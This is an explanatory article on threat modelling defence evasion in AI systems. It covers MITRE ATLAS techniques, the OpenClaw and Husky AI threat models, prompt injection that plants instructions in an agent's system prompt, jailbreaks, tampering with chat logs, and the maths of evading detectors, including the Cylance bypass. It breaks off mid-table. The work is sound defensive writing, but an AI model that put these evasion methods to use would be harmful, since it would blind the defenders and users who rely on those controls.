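# Threat modelling for defence evasion in AI and machine-learning systems

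## What defence evasion means in a machine-learning system

Defence evasion is what an attacker does to avoid detection or get round a security control. The term comes from ordinary computer security, where it includes giving a malicious program the name of a legitimate one, or deleting the record of commands an intruder has typed. It matters for machine learning because many security products now rely on a trained model to judge whether a file, login or payment is harmful, and attackers try to fool that model. Organisations also run other machine-learning systems, such as chat assistants that read company documents, and an intruder who gets into one wants to stay unnoticed.

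How well an attacker can hide depends on which part of the system they have reached.

### The parts of a system and what a foothold gives

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant, a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up policy documents and can approve small payments. The attacker's options at each point come mostly from *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a not-for-profit American research organisation. A foothold is the first access an attacker holds inside a system, such as a stolen account, a poisoned document or a malicious package.

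The assistant's model was built from training data by a pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares the data and fits the model to it. An attacker who can write to either the data or the pipeline can add or relabel examples so that the finished model misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. MITRE notes that this behaviour may persist in the model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. An investigator who checks the dataset after that point may therefore find nothing wrong with it, even though the model still misbehaves.

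Finished models go into a model registry, the store from which other systems fetch them. An attacker with write access to the registry can edit or swap a model without touching its training. Besides numerical weights, a model file may contain the template that assembles the text the model receives. An attacker who edits this template can insert standing instructions into every conversation without changing the weights, so a check that compares only the weights will miss the change.

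The inference service loads the model and answers requests. An attacker with a stolen key or session cookie can send requests as somebody else and, depending on whose cookie it is, may also read chat histories or open an agent's control panel. Anyone who can query the model, including an ordinary customer, can learn from its replies.

The assistant answers questions using policy documents that it fetches from a document store when asked, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker may be able to write to the store without breaking in. If the store takes in emails or support tickets, the attacker can send one containing text that the model will later read. That text can be false, or it can be a prompt injection, which is content from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The store also contains anything staff have carelessly filed in it, including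 passwords.

The assistant is an agent because it can approve payments. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to send email, run code or change records. MITRE observes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, so an attacker who steers one can use those permissions. If several agents share a configuration file, one malicious edit affects them all and remains after any one of them is shut down.

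Logs and monitors hold telemetry, the system's records of prompts, outputs, tool calls, accesses and changes. Reading them shows an attacker what the defenders can see. Write access is worse because it lets the attacker remove evidence of what they did elsewhere in the system. This may be the most valuable foothold for an attacker who wants to hide, even though it offers no customer data to sell or payments to redirect.

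An intruder can usually move from one part of the system to another. MITRE describes attackers moving from a first foothold towards model registries, notebooks, training pipelines and the databases that hold documents for retrieval. A stolen support login can therefore threaten the integrity of a model that the support team does not know about.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security engineers mostly describe attackers' behaviour using the vocabulary of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. The newer catalogue is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), it is modelled on ATT&CK and complements it, and its entries are based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre, says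 a separate catalogue is needed because traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

Both catalogues are organised into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords. MITRE calls this the "why" of an action. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. ATLAS gives each an identifier. For example, AML.TA0007 is the tactic Defense Evasion (MITRE uses the American spelling), and AML.T0015 is the technique Evade AI Model.

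One technique can serve several tactics, so Evade AI Model appears under Initial Access and Impact as well as Defense Evasion. For example, a deepfake that fools a face check may also let the attacker in.

ATLAS has sixteen tactics, ordered roughly from reconnaissance to damage. Fourteen link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers gaining any form of access to a model, from use of an online service to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

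MITRE defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. ATLAS links each mitigation to particular techniques and gives specific advice for each pairing. For example, mitigation AML.M0035 involves testing a system with controlled attacks. To counter disguised prompts, ATLAS advises testing with encoded, visually hidden and multilingual instructions, then using whatever gets through to improve how inputs are inspected.

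Each technique also has a maturity label. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research setting, "demonstrated" that a red team or researcher has made it work against a realistic system, and "realised" that attackers have used it in an actual incident. The label grades the evidence for a technique, not how likely or harmful an attack would be. It can also lag behind events. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing "feasible", yet the same entry cites several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. An engineer who excluded every technique below "realised" would therefore miss a threat that criminals have already used to steal money.

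### Two meanings of the term

The definition of AML.TA0007 opens with an adversary who is "trying to avoid being detected by AI-enabled security software". MITRE's example is a malware detector. On this reading, the AI protects something else that the attacker wants. The 2023 fact sheet mentions such a case, an attack on a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

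MITRE's next sentence more broadly covers any technique for avoiding detection throughout a compromise. Most entries under the tactic fit only this second reading, in which the attacker has entered or is abusing the AI system. For example, editing a victim's chat history and inserting a false citation into an assistant's answer have nothing to do with malware detectors.

The two situations give defenders different problems. An attacker who fools a malware detector may never need to break into any AI system, and the only trace in the detector's own records may be one file among millions marked harmless. An intruder inside the claims assistant has to send prompts, fetch documents or call tools, and each action can leave a record unless someone fails to keep it or tampers with it. Different people are usually responsible for the two problems. The maker of a security product can retrain a detection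 model (a machine-learning model that classifies files, traffic, transactions or people as harmful or harmless), while the insurer's own staff decide what the assistant logs.

Abusing an AI system and evading AI-enabled security software can overlap. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside a language model's own training that checks its inputs, outputs or actions, and some guardrails are machine-learning classifiers. Someone who gets a disguised instruction past one of these classifiers is doing both at once. Asking what the attacker deceived is more helpful for deciding which control has to improve than asking which category the attack belongs to.

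### The techniques under the tactic

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE links fifteen techniques and one sub-technique to Defense Evasion. The grouping below is not MITRE's, and a few entries could fit in more than one group.

| What the attacker deceives | Identifier | Technique | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection model or other security software | AML.T0015 | Evade AI Model | An altered input or deepfake that a model misclassifies |
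| Detection model or other security software | AML.T0097 | Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion | Malware that changes its behaviour in an analysis environment |
| Detection model or other security software | AML.T0107 | Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Use of a software flaw to bypass a security feature |
| Language-model filter | AML.T0054 | LLM Jailbreak | Getting a model to override its safety behaviour or guardrails |
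| Language-model filter | AML.T0068 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hiding or encoding instructions so that filters and people miss them |
| Language-model filter | AML.T0071 | False RAG Entry Injection | A fake document nested inside a regular entry in the store |
| Language-model filter | AML.T0094 | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Instructions that wait for a later event |
| Supply-chain check | AML.T0073 | Impersonation | Posing as a trusted person or organisation |
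| Supply-chain check | AML.T0074 | Masquerading | Names, locations or metadata that make an artefact look legitimate |
| Supply-chain check | AML.T0076 | Corrupt AI Model | A deliberately broken model file that defeats a scanner |
| Supply-chain check | AML.T0109 | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | A legitimate component that turns malicious in an update |
| Supply-chain check | AML.T0111 | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | Building up trust in a component so that people adopt it |
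| User or investigator | AML.T0067 | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Shaping an answer so that the user trusts it |
| User or investigator | AML.T0067.000 | Citations | Wrong, invented or misleading citations in an answer |
| User or investigator | AML.T0081 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changing an agent's instructions, tools or safety settings |
| User or investigator | AML.T0092 | Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Editing or deleting messages to cover tracks |

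The supply chain here means the outside sources from which an organisation takes its AI artefacts: model files, datasets, templates, configurations and agent tools. Impersonation is in that group because MITRE mentions model repositories and software registries as targets, but it works just as well on an employee over the telephone. Exploitation for Defense Evasion fits the scheme worst, because exploiting a software flaw does not deceive anyone. The placement of Modify AI Agent Configuration is also a judgement call, since an attacker who turns off the approval step on payments both disables a control and deceives the manager who believes it is still on.

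At least seven of the fifteen techniques are labelled "realised", including Evade AI Model, LLM Jailbreak and four of the five supply-chain techniques. Every technique in the last group is labelled only "demonstrated". Real attackers may seldom doctor chat histories or citations, but the missing "realised" label is weak evidence that nobody does, because intruders who cover their tracks well don't appear in incident reports.

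### Concealment under other tactics

A defender who plans only against the techniques that ATLAS lists under Defence Evasion (AML.TA0007) will miss a good part of what attackers do to hide. Covert command channels are the clearest example. In AI Service API (AML.T0096), attackers pass commands to a compromised machine inside the normal traffic of an AI service, which MITRE says they may do to avoid detection. MITRE rates the technique "realised" and cites Microsoft's report on SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API in this way. Yet ATLAS lists the technique only under Command and Control. It also lists AI Agent (AML.T0108) only under that tactic, although the attacker uses the victim's own agent as the channel and may tell it not to report its actions to the user.

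ATLAS also uses tactics other than defence evasion to classify some techniques that can help attackers avoid detection. AI Agent Tool Poisoning is under Persistence, though a poisoned email tool can deliver the requested message and secretly copy it to the attacker. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which stolen data leaves through an apparently legitimate tool call, is listed only under Exfiltration. Generate Malicious Commands, in which attackers use a language model to write new commands so that there is no fixed signature to match, is under AI Attack Staging.

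MITRE groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal. An attacker who sets up a hidden command channel mainly wants to send commands, so MITRE reasonably lists the technique outside defence evasion. Because attackers can pursue almost any goal covertly, the defence evasion tactic is a poor checklist of concealment techniques, and a defender has to read the technique descriptions across the whole catalogue to find them.

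### What became of the tactic in ATT&CK

ATLAS took its Defense Evasion tactic from ATT&CK, which has since replaced it with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists this split among the biggest changes in version 19, released on 28 April 2026. MITRE defines Stealth, which keeps the old identifier TA0005, as concealment by blending in or giving off fewer signals, without modifying security controls or compromising the feeds that monitoring depends on. Defense Impairment, TA0112, covers attacks that break security mechanisms so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening".

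The July 2026 release of ATLAS came three months later and still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which links to TA0005. That link now leads to Stealth, which by definition leaves the defences intact. Stealth fits LLM Prompt Obfuscation well enough, but it does not fit an attacker who switches off an agent's safety settings. That is effectively Defense Impairment (TA0112), and the ATLAS tactic has no link to it.

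Some links between individual ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques no longer match either. Exploitation for Defense Evasion in ATLAS refers to ATT&CK's T1211, which MITRE now calls Exploitation for Stealth. But the ATLAS entry also covers disabling security software. According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from a security-testing vendor, ATT&CK version 19 has a separate technique for that, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687). ATLAS also links Exploitation for Credential Access to T1211, which looks like an error. ATT&CK's own new division between stealth and defense impairment isn't entirely clear, because the description of Exploitation for Stealth includes suppressing logs, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the monitoring feeds alone.

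For a security team, the change is partly clerical. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users of its monitoring software that custom detection rules can no longer carry a tactic or technique from version 18 or earlier, so rules filed under Defense Evasion must be reassigned. A team that also uses ATLAS has to choose the new tactic for each technique by hand, based on whether the attacker hid from a working control or broke it. This distinction affects the response, because a working control's records are worth searching again with better rules, whereas a broken control's records may be missing or false.

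The split has remained in place since then. According to the October notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK keeps the fifteen tactics for enterprise systems and adds techniques that target or use AI. The two catalogues therefore overlap more than they did when MITRE wrote the ATLAS definition.

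## How engineers build the threat model

A catalogue like ATLAS describes what attackers do to AI systems in general. Security engineers build a threat model to work out which of those techniques matter for a particular system. A threat model is a structured account of what the system must protect, who may attack it, which paths they may take, and what the defenders do about each one.

This section uses two published threat models of very different systems as examples. Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 post on a security blog, covers Husky AI, a small demonstration service that decides whether a photograph shows a husky. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers an agent platform that people command through chat apps such as WhatsApp and extend with "skills" from a marketplace, ClawHub. The OpenClaw community still labels its document version 1.0-draft,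 so some of its gaps may be unfinished work.

### The steps in order

The engineer begins by drawing every component, with an arrow for each data flow between them. OpenClaw lists six flows and records the source, destination, content and protection of each. Flow F5, for example, carries skill code from ClawHub to the agent, and its protections are moderation and scanning. Replies are easy to forget. Flow F4 is the agent's request to an outside website, with a block on requests to internal network addresses, but no flow represents the page that comes back, which is where an attacker would put a prompt injection.

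Next, the engineer marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. OpenClaw's threat model has five: where chat messages enter, between sessions, and around tool execution, outside content, and the supply of skills. Filters tend to sit on these boundaries, so marking them also gives the engineer a first list of controls that an attacker would want to evade.

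The third step is to list the assets. For Husky AI these are the training images, the public prediction service, the stored model, the notebook used to write and run the code, and the keys for image search and remote login. The list omits logs, which a threat model that covers defence evasion should include, along with detection rules and approval settings.

The engineer then describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, for example "wants a false photograph accepted, has a copy of the model, can send unlimited queries". It is safest to assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Writing the knowledge down separately also exposes conflicts between entries. The Husky AI author accepted the risk that someone might copy the model, since only a limit on upload size had kept the weights from being public. For attackers who try image after image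 until one fools the model, the author proposed rate limiting. Accepting the risk of copying weakened this defence, because an attacker with a copy can practise offline, and MITRE warns that query limits may not protect against such attacks.

An attack path is the sequence of steps from a foothold to the goal. OpenClaw sets out three. In one, the attacker publishes a malicious skill, evades moderation and steals credentials. Other paths come from security researchers' demonstrations. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes one in which a prompt injection led to a script running. The script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. Once planted, these instructions are on the trusted side of the boundary, where a filter on incoming web pages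 won't detect them.

Engineers choose mitigations after mapping the attack paths, because they need to know which step each mitigation interrupts. The Husky AI threat model gives each threat a status, such as mitigated, partially mitigated or accepted, and usually a "red team opportunity", meaning a test of whether the control works. It marks the threat of someone altering images in transit as mitigated, but still includes a test to confirm that the code verifies the server's certificate. Testing mitigated threats is also worthwhile for defence evasion, because a filter can appear to work until someone tries to get round it.

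Last, the engineer records the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen mitigations are in place. A reason is more useful than a rating alone because the next reviewer can see what would change the assessment. Embrace the Red also cautions that a threat considered mitigated may not stay that way, so each entry needs a review date.

### STRIDE and the attacks that fit it badly

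STRIDE is Microsoft's scheme for sorting threats into six categories, whose initials form the name. Engineers go through the diagram and try to think of at least one threat in each category for every asset. The examples below come from the Husky AI threat model, which sometimes puts one threat in several categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person, machine or source | Inserting images into traffic from the image search service |
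| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Altering the stored training images |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Changing the model file and denying it |
| Information disclosure | Reads something that should be private | Copying the stored model |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Deleting the training images |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains permissions they should not have | Exploiting a memory error in the image-processing code |

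Most attacks on the service fit easily into these categories. The author hesitated only over attacks that query the model to find a picture it misclassifies, then chose spoofing because the attacker is trying to trick the algorithm. However, the appendix to the same post lists this attack as "Tampering (Perturbation)".

Microsoft's own engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), chose different categories again in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. They liken an input built to get a chosen label to elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model, and random misclassification to a temporary denial of service. Together, the two documents place one family of attacks in four of the six categories.

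STRIDE works best when an attacker breaks a rule about identity or permission, but someone can fool Husky AI without breaking any. They are who they claim to be, they upload a picture they are allowed to upload, and the service runs the right code. Only the model's classification is wrong. The STRIDE category matters because engineers use it to choose a remedy. Authentication, the usual remedy for spoofing, does not stop the model from misclassifying a picture.

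Data poisoning and prompt injection cause similar trouble. Someone who poisons a dataset open to public contributions tampers with it using a permission they legitimately hold. Prompt injection is closest to elevation of privilege, since a stranger's text directs an agent that has its owner's permissions, but no account is taken over and no access rule fails. In both cases, the engineer can keep STRIDE for the ordinary parts of the system and add a separate line for each model that reads "gives the wrong answer without any rule being broken".

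The STRIDE category of repudiation suits concealment well because it raises the question of whether anyone could prove who changed a model. The Husky AI threat model notes that people often forget this category. It lists repudiation as "Not mitigated", with a question about whether the system had any custom logging.

### What Microsoft's guidance adds

Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance to supplement Microsoft's normal security reviews. They observe that security engineers and data scientists typically have different skills, so much of the document consists of questions the two groups can work through together.

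The biggest change is to trust boundaries. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it. The threat model therefore includes the data store and its hosts, with a boundary between them and the training pipeline even if one company owns everything. Reviewers must answer "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" and say whether they could isolate the bad data and retrain, or go back to an earlier model.

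Under the guidance, reviewers also identify every outside dependency and front end. A customer with a valid account may put their own website in front of a company's model and resell access. The account in the logs might then belong to a respectable business, while the person probing the model for ways around its defences is one of that business's customers, unknown to the model's owner.

A second part of the document lists attacks, with mitigations and a severity for each. Targeted misclassification is "critical", while inputs that only lower the model's confidence are "important". These are sensible starting values, but mislabelling a malicious program should be rated as more severe than mislabelling a photo of a husky. The document is also dated. Written in 2019, it describes data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning and does not cover prompt injection or agents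 with tools.

### Four questions for every detection point

A detection point is any place where a program or person decides whether something is harmful, such as a malware classifier, a prompt filter or a marketplace scanner. An ordinary threat model often lists it only as a mitigation. In defence evasion the detection point is itself a target, so the engineer should ask four questions about it, several of which closely resemble Microsoft's.

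The threat model should state exactly what signal the detector reads, because attackers can hide harmful content in anything the system later uses but the detector doesn't examine. OpenClaw notes that ClawHub scans only text files. It rates this check "medium" and describes it as still exploitable. A scanner may also examine a skill as published and miss harmful code that the skill loads later.

**Who can write to that signal?** The author of a skill writes every line that ClawHub's scanner reads. The marketplace also requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old, which an attacker can satisfy by waiting but not by rewording the skill. The question applies to training as well as use. In one of Microsoft's examples, people submit an antivirus program as malware so that the detection model learns to flag it.

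**What can the attacker learn from the system's responses?** An attacker can use confidence scores to see whether each change is helping. MITRE recommends withholding the scores or making them less precise, and returning only what the application needs. A yes-or-no answer still reveals information if the attacker can query the system often enough, which is the reason for rate limits. Neither measure helps once the attacker has a good substitute model to practise on. Marshall and colleagues point out that such practice may produce no noticeable traffic at the real service.

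**What happens when a control misses an attack?** The engineer should follow the missed input to the next control, or establish that there isn't one. OpenClaw has no sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to separate an installed skill from the agent's privileges, so if the marketplace misses one malicious skill, an attacker can gain access to whatever the agent can reach. The engineer should also consider false alarms, because Marshall and colleagues describe attackers producing them in large numbers to overwhelm the staff who read alerts. After dismissing several hundred false alarms, staff may well dismiss a real alert.

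### Attaching ATLAS techniques to OpenClaw's data flows

Once the diagram is finished, an engineer can search ATLAS for techniques that could use each flow and write their identifiers beside the boundary they cross. OpenClaw instead arranges its threats by ATLAS tactic. Under *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)*, each threat has fields for its ATLAS identifier, description, attack vector, affected components, current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations. There is no field for the flow, so the first row below is an inference from the affected components.

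| | T-EVADE-001: Moderation pattern bypass | T-EVADE-002: Content wrapper escape |
|---|---|---|
| Flow and boundary | F5, supply chain | Content returned after F4, external content |
| What the attacker does | Writes a skill that gets past ClawHub's checks | Writes outside content that breaks out of the markers around it |
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data | AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data |
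| Current mitigations | Pattern rules, code scanning, review by a language model, VirusTotal | Random markers, a security notice, detection of forged markers |
| Likelihood and impact | High, medium | Not rated |
| Risk and priority | Medium, P2 | Not rated |
| Residual risk | Medium | Medium |
| Recommendation | Keep adding patterns and behaviours as new evasions appear | Check outputs as well as wrapping inputs |

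The chosen technique, crafting adversarial data, is too broad. MITRE lists it under AI Attack Staging, not Defense Evasion. Evade AI Model would fit an attempt to fool the language model that reviews skills, and LLM Prompt Obfuscation would fit some wrapper escapes. Because both threats have the same identifier, an engineer who looks up MITRE's mitigations will find the same advice for a marketplace scanner and for a web page with hidden instructions.

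OpenClaw's ratings are also hard to follow. T-EVADE-001 has high likelihood and medium impact, and is rated medium risk and priority P2. T-IMPACT-002, which OpenClaw plans to address by limiting each sender's request rate, has the same likelihood and impact but is rated high risk and priority P1. Nine of the 22 threats, including T-EVADE-002, have no rating in the matrix.

A more serious problem with the "medium" rating is that T-EVADE-001 is the middle step in the path to stolen credentials, and OpenClaw gives the steps on either side its top priority, P0. Getting past a scanner does little damage by itself, so the rating is defensible for the step alone, but in this path that step lets a malicious skill reach users. OpenClaw's P0 recommendation, a sandbox for skills, is a good plan because it would limit the damage from whatever the scanner misses. It is probably better than trying to detect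 every new disguise, but the lower rating makes sense only once the sandbox exists.

None of the nine recommendations in the index refers to either evasion threat. Output validation, another P0 item, is much the same as the remedy proposed for T-EVADE-002, but OpenClaw links it only to two prompt-injection threats. An engineer who postpones that work could leave the wrapper without its backup and not notice. Both evasion entries also concern getting input past a filter. Neither covers an intruder who edits transcripts or agent settings afterwards, a gap that asking STRIDE's repudiation question would have helped to address.

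### Cisco's criticisms of ATLAS

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) criticises ATLAS for gaps in its coverage, for relying on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones, and for prescribing no controls or governance. Cisco was launching a competing framework, which scores "Yes" on all seven dimensions in the report's comparison table.

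The complaint about controls was largely wrong when Cisco published it. According to MITRE, the September 2025 release of ATLAS already contained 26 mitigations. MITRE created at least nine more that October and November, including limits on agents' permissions, human approval of their actions, and restrictions on tool use once untrusted data has reached the model. ATLAS does lack governance rules, so organisations have to look elsewhere to settle who must apply a mitigation, how well it has to work and who may approve an exception. Some entries are also only a sentence or two long.

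Cisco's argument about documented attacks is stronger. ATLAS does include techniques labelled only "feasible", but even those have worked in research. Two of the "feasible" entries in the July 2026 release are reading a company's technical blogs and reading its researchers' journal papers to learn how it uses AI, neither of which is speculative. MITRE doesn't try to list attacks that nobody has demonstrated, so engineers who want them in the threat model have to identify them themselves.

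Evidence of use is one of the few quick ways to shorten a long list of threats. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool suggested 96 threats for Husky AI, a small system, and the author reports that engineers often complain about the noise. Waiting for evidence causes delay, which MITRE has tried to reduce. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and a faster process for analysing new incidents.

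Cisco's table marks ATLAS "No" for coverage of systems with several agents or tools. "Partial" would have been fairer even when the table was made, because MITRE's September 2025 release had already added techniques for agents. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from their project, which extended the coverage of agents and language models. They work on behalf of ATLAS, and a count doesn't measure quality, but Cisco's "No" is clearly out of date. ATLAS doesn't cover harmful content as a subject in its own right, but this matters little for defence evasion. Its gap in attacks that combine several media matters more. Cisco has a separate objective for these attacks, including those that exploit contradictions between inputs, and a team whose system accepts voice or video should consult it.

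### What other methods leave out

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani designed STRIDE-AI, described in their 2022 paper, for machine-learning pipelines, which plain STRIDE handles awkwardly. The engineer lists the ways each asset, such as a dataset or a trained model, could fail and what would follow, a technique borrowed from reliability engineering. The engineer then matches each failure to a STRIDE threat and the security property it endangers. This means the engineer can record that a detection model might miss an attack before deciding which category of threat that is. The method is weaker at capturing the order of an attacker's steps, and it predates the spread of agents that call tools, so an engineer could list every way a model might fail and still not see how a poisoned email leads to a payment.

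MAESTRO, which was made for agents, divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, applied it to OpenClaw, so the result can be compared directly with the project's own threat model. The MAESTRO analysis includes a high-severity threat in which an attacker shifts the conversation gradually over many messages until the model does something it would have refused if asked outright. OpenClaw's own list maps no threat to the ATLAS technique LLM Jailbreak. The Cloud Security Alliance also names the source files for the mitigations it lists, so a reader can check that the code exists, but not that it would stop a determined attacker. MAESTRO has no counterpart to ATLAS's maturity labels, so the engineer has to look elsewhere for evidence that anyone has used an attack.

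Cisco's framework is a catalogue like ATLAS, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It is unusually specific about attacks that activate only against a particular model, tool or environment, which a scanner testing under other conditions could easily miss. But it also splits concealment across categories, with "Detection Evasion" under supply-chain compromise and "Adversarial Evasion" and masquerading as separate objectives. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for prescribing no controls, but their own report presents catalogues of controls as part of a vision for future standardisation.

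None of these methods requires the engineer to ask all four questions at each detection point, so a team has to add the missing ones to whichever method it picks. Most teams can reasonably start by applying STRIDE to the data-flow diagram and then searching ATLAS at each boundary. A team with a complex training pipeline will get more from STRIDE-AI, and one running several agents should add MAESTRO.

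## Inputs that make a detection model miss an attack

If a detection point relies on a trained model, an attacker can keep changing an input until the model misclassifies it. ATLAS lists this as Evade AI Model (AML.T0015). Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example if it still serves the attacker's purpose. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) places evasion after training, which separates it from poisoning the training data. The attacker doesn't change the model, so checking the model file for tampering won't reveal the attack.

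Evasion doesn't always take expertise. After the blogging site Tumblr restricted adult content in December 2018, some users got posts past its automated flagging by adding innocent, out-of-place material, according to Winder and colleagues. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) places the same attack under NISTAML.022 and NISTAML.025 in the taxonomy of NIST, the American standards agency.

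### What the attacker has to find

Suppose a malware detector converts each file into a list of numbers, x. These numbers are features, such as the file's size or how many outside functions it uses. The detector calculates a score s(x) and flags the file if the score is above zero. An attacker whose file the detector flags is looking for a change d such that

s(x + d) ≤ 0 and cost(d) ≤ B

where B is the most the attacker can afford. In research on image classifiers, the cost is usually the size of the change, because a person might notice a large one. Nobody inspects the bytes of a program in that way, so a malware author can often add a lot of material cheaply. The author's real costs are time and the risk of breaking the program.

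The changed file must still run and do its harm, which rules out many values of d. A program that has to contact a remote server can't drop its networking functions. Features also change together, since adding material to a file changes both its size and its byte statistics. For network traffic, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) points out that a change to the features may not match any packets that someone could send. In payment fraud, the money must still reach an account that the fraudster controls.

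Researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change only the numbers the model receives as input, from problem-space attacks, which produce a real file or real traffic. A feature-space result shows that some input values make the model miss an attack, but not that anyone can build a working file or real traffic with those values.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which features affect the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the verdicts. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an adversarial example for a stand-in model without contacting the target, then uses it against the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

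*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes problem-space attacks on malware detectors as almost always black-box. The step from a program to its features can't be reversed or differentiated, so an attacker who knows the ideal feature values still doesn't know how to write the file. That obstacle now looks weaker. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, describe an encoding trick that lets an attacker use the model's gradient to choose among changes to a real Android app. (The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as each feature changes.)

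### A worked linear example

Take a detector with three features, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1:

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

The input (1, 0, 1) scores 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the detector flags it. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most e. Lowering x₁ by e reduces the score by 2e, raising x₂ by e reduces it by e, and lowering x₃ by e reduces it by 0.5e. Together, these changes reduce the score by 3.5e, so it reaches zero when e is 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43.

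For any linear model, the smallest change e to each feature that cancels the score is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum tends to grow with the number of features, so a detector with many features can often be evaded by small changes to each. If a detector has 1,000 features with weights of 0.01, the sum is 10, and changing each feature by 0.15 cancels a score of 1.5, although each change moves the score by only 0.0015.

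Attackers need to keep the file working, which can prevent them from evading the detector. Suppose the three features are yes-or-no facts about a file, and the malware can't work without the first and third. The only change left is to add the second feature, which lowers the score to 0.5. The detector still flags the file, although the calculation with e suggested that evasion was possible.

A deep network consists of many such weighted sums with non-linear steps between them. Near a given input, the gradient plays the role of the weights in this example, so an attacker can make the same calculation and often find a change that works. This helps explain why a network that is very accurate on ordinary files may still be easy to fool. However, the gradient changes as the input moves, so dividing the score by the sum of the gradient's absolute values only estimates the distance to the boundary.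 We also can't use the example to predict how often real networks fail, or whether an attack on one network will transfer to another. Some malware detectors aren't networks. EMBER, a common research benchmark, uses decision trees, whose score changes in jumps, so attackers search for a successful change by trial and error instead of following a gradient.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to get almost any malware past it. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they analysed the product's engine and model and found that it relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a file, and had a strong bias in favour of one video game. The researchers added strings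 from the game to the end of malicious files without changing the malicious code. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* reports that the product then missed almost 90% of 384 altered programs, including all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019.

Cylance disputed the scale of the problem. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. It adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

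Cylance released a fix within three days. It added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on face recognition and other image models, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes evasion harder.

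### Malware detectors in recent studies

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five generators on real Windows malware. A generator automatically alters malware and checks whether the result evades a detector. They kept the best altered version of each file and tested it on a version of the EMBER detector trained on 2018 data. Of 44,347 files sorted by malware family, 98.35% evaded detection, as did 92.20% of 33,596 files sorted by type.

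These rates overstate the generators' success, because EMBER detected only 42.1% of the original files in the set sorted by family and 73.4% in the other set. A fairer measure is the fall in detection, from about 42% to 2% in the first set and from about 73% to 8% in the second. This comparison is rough because Košťál and Jureček left out files for which every generator failed. The loss is still severe, although EMBER is an old detector that was already performing poorly.

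Košťál and Jureček also collect results that the developers of earlier generators reported. These results suggest that direct access to the target makes a large difference.

| Generator | Target | How the attack reached it | Files that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
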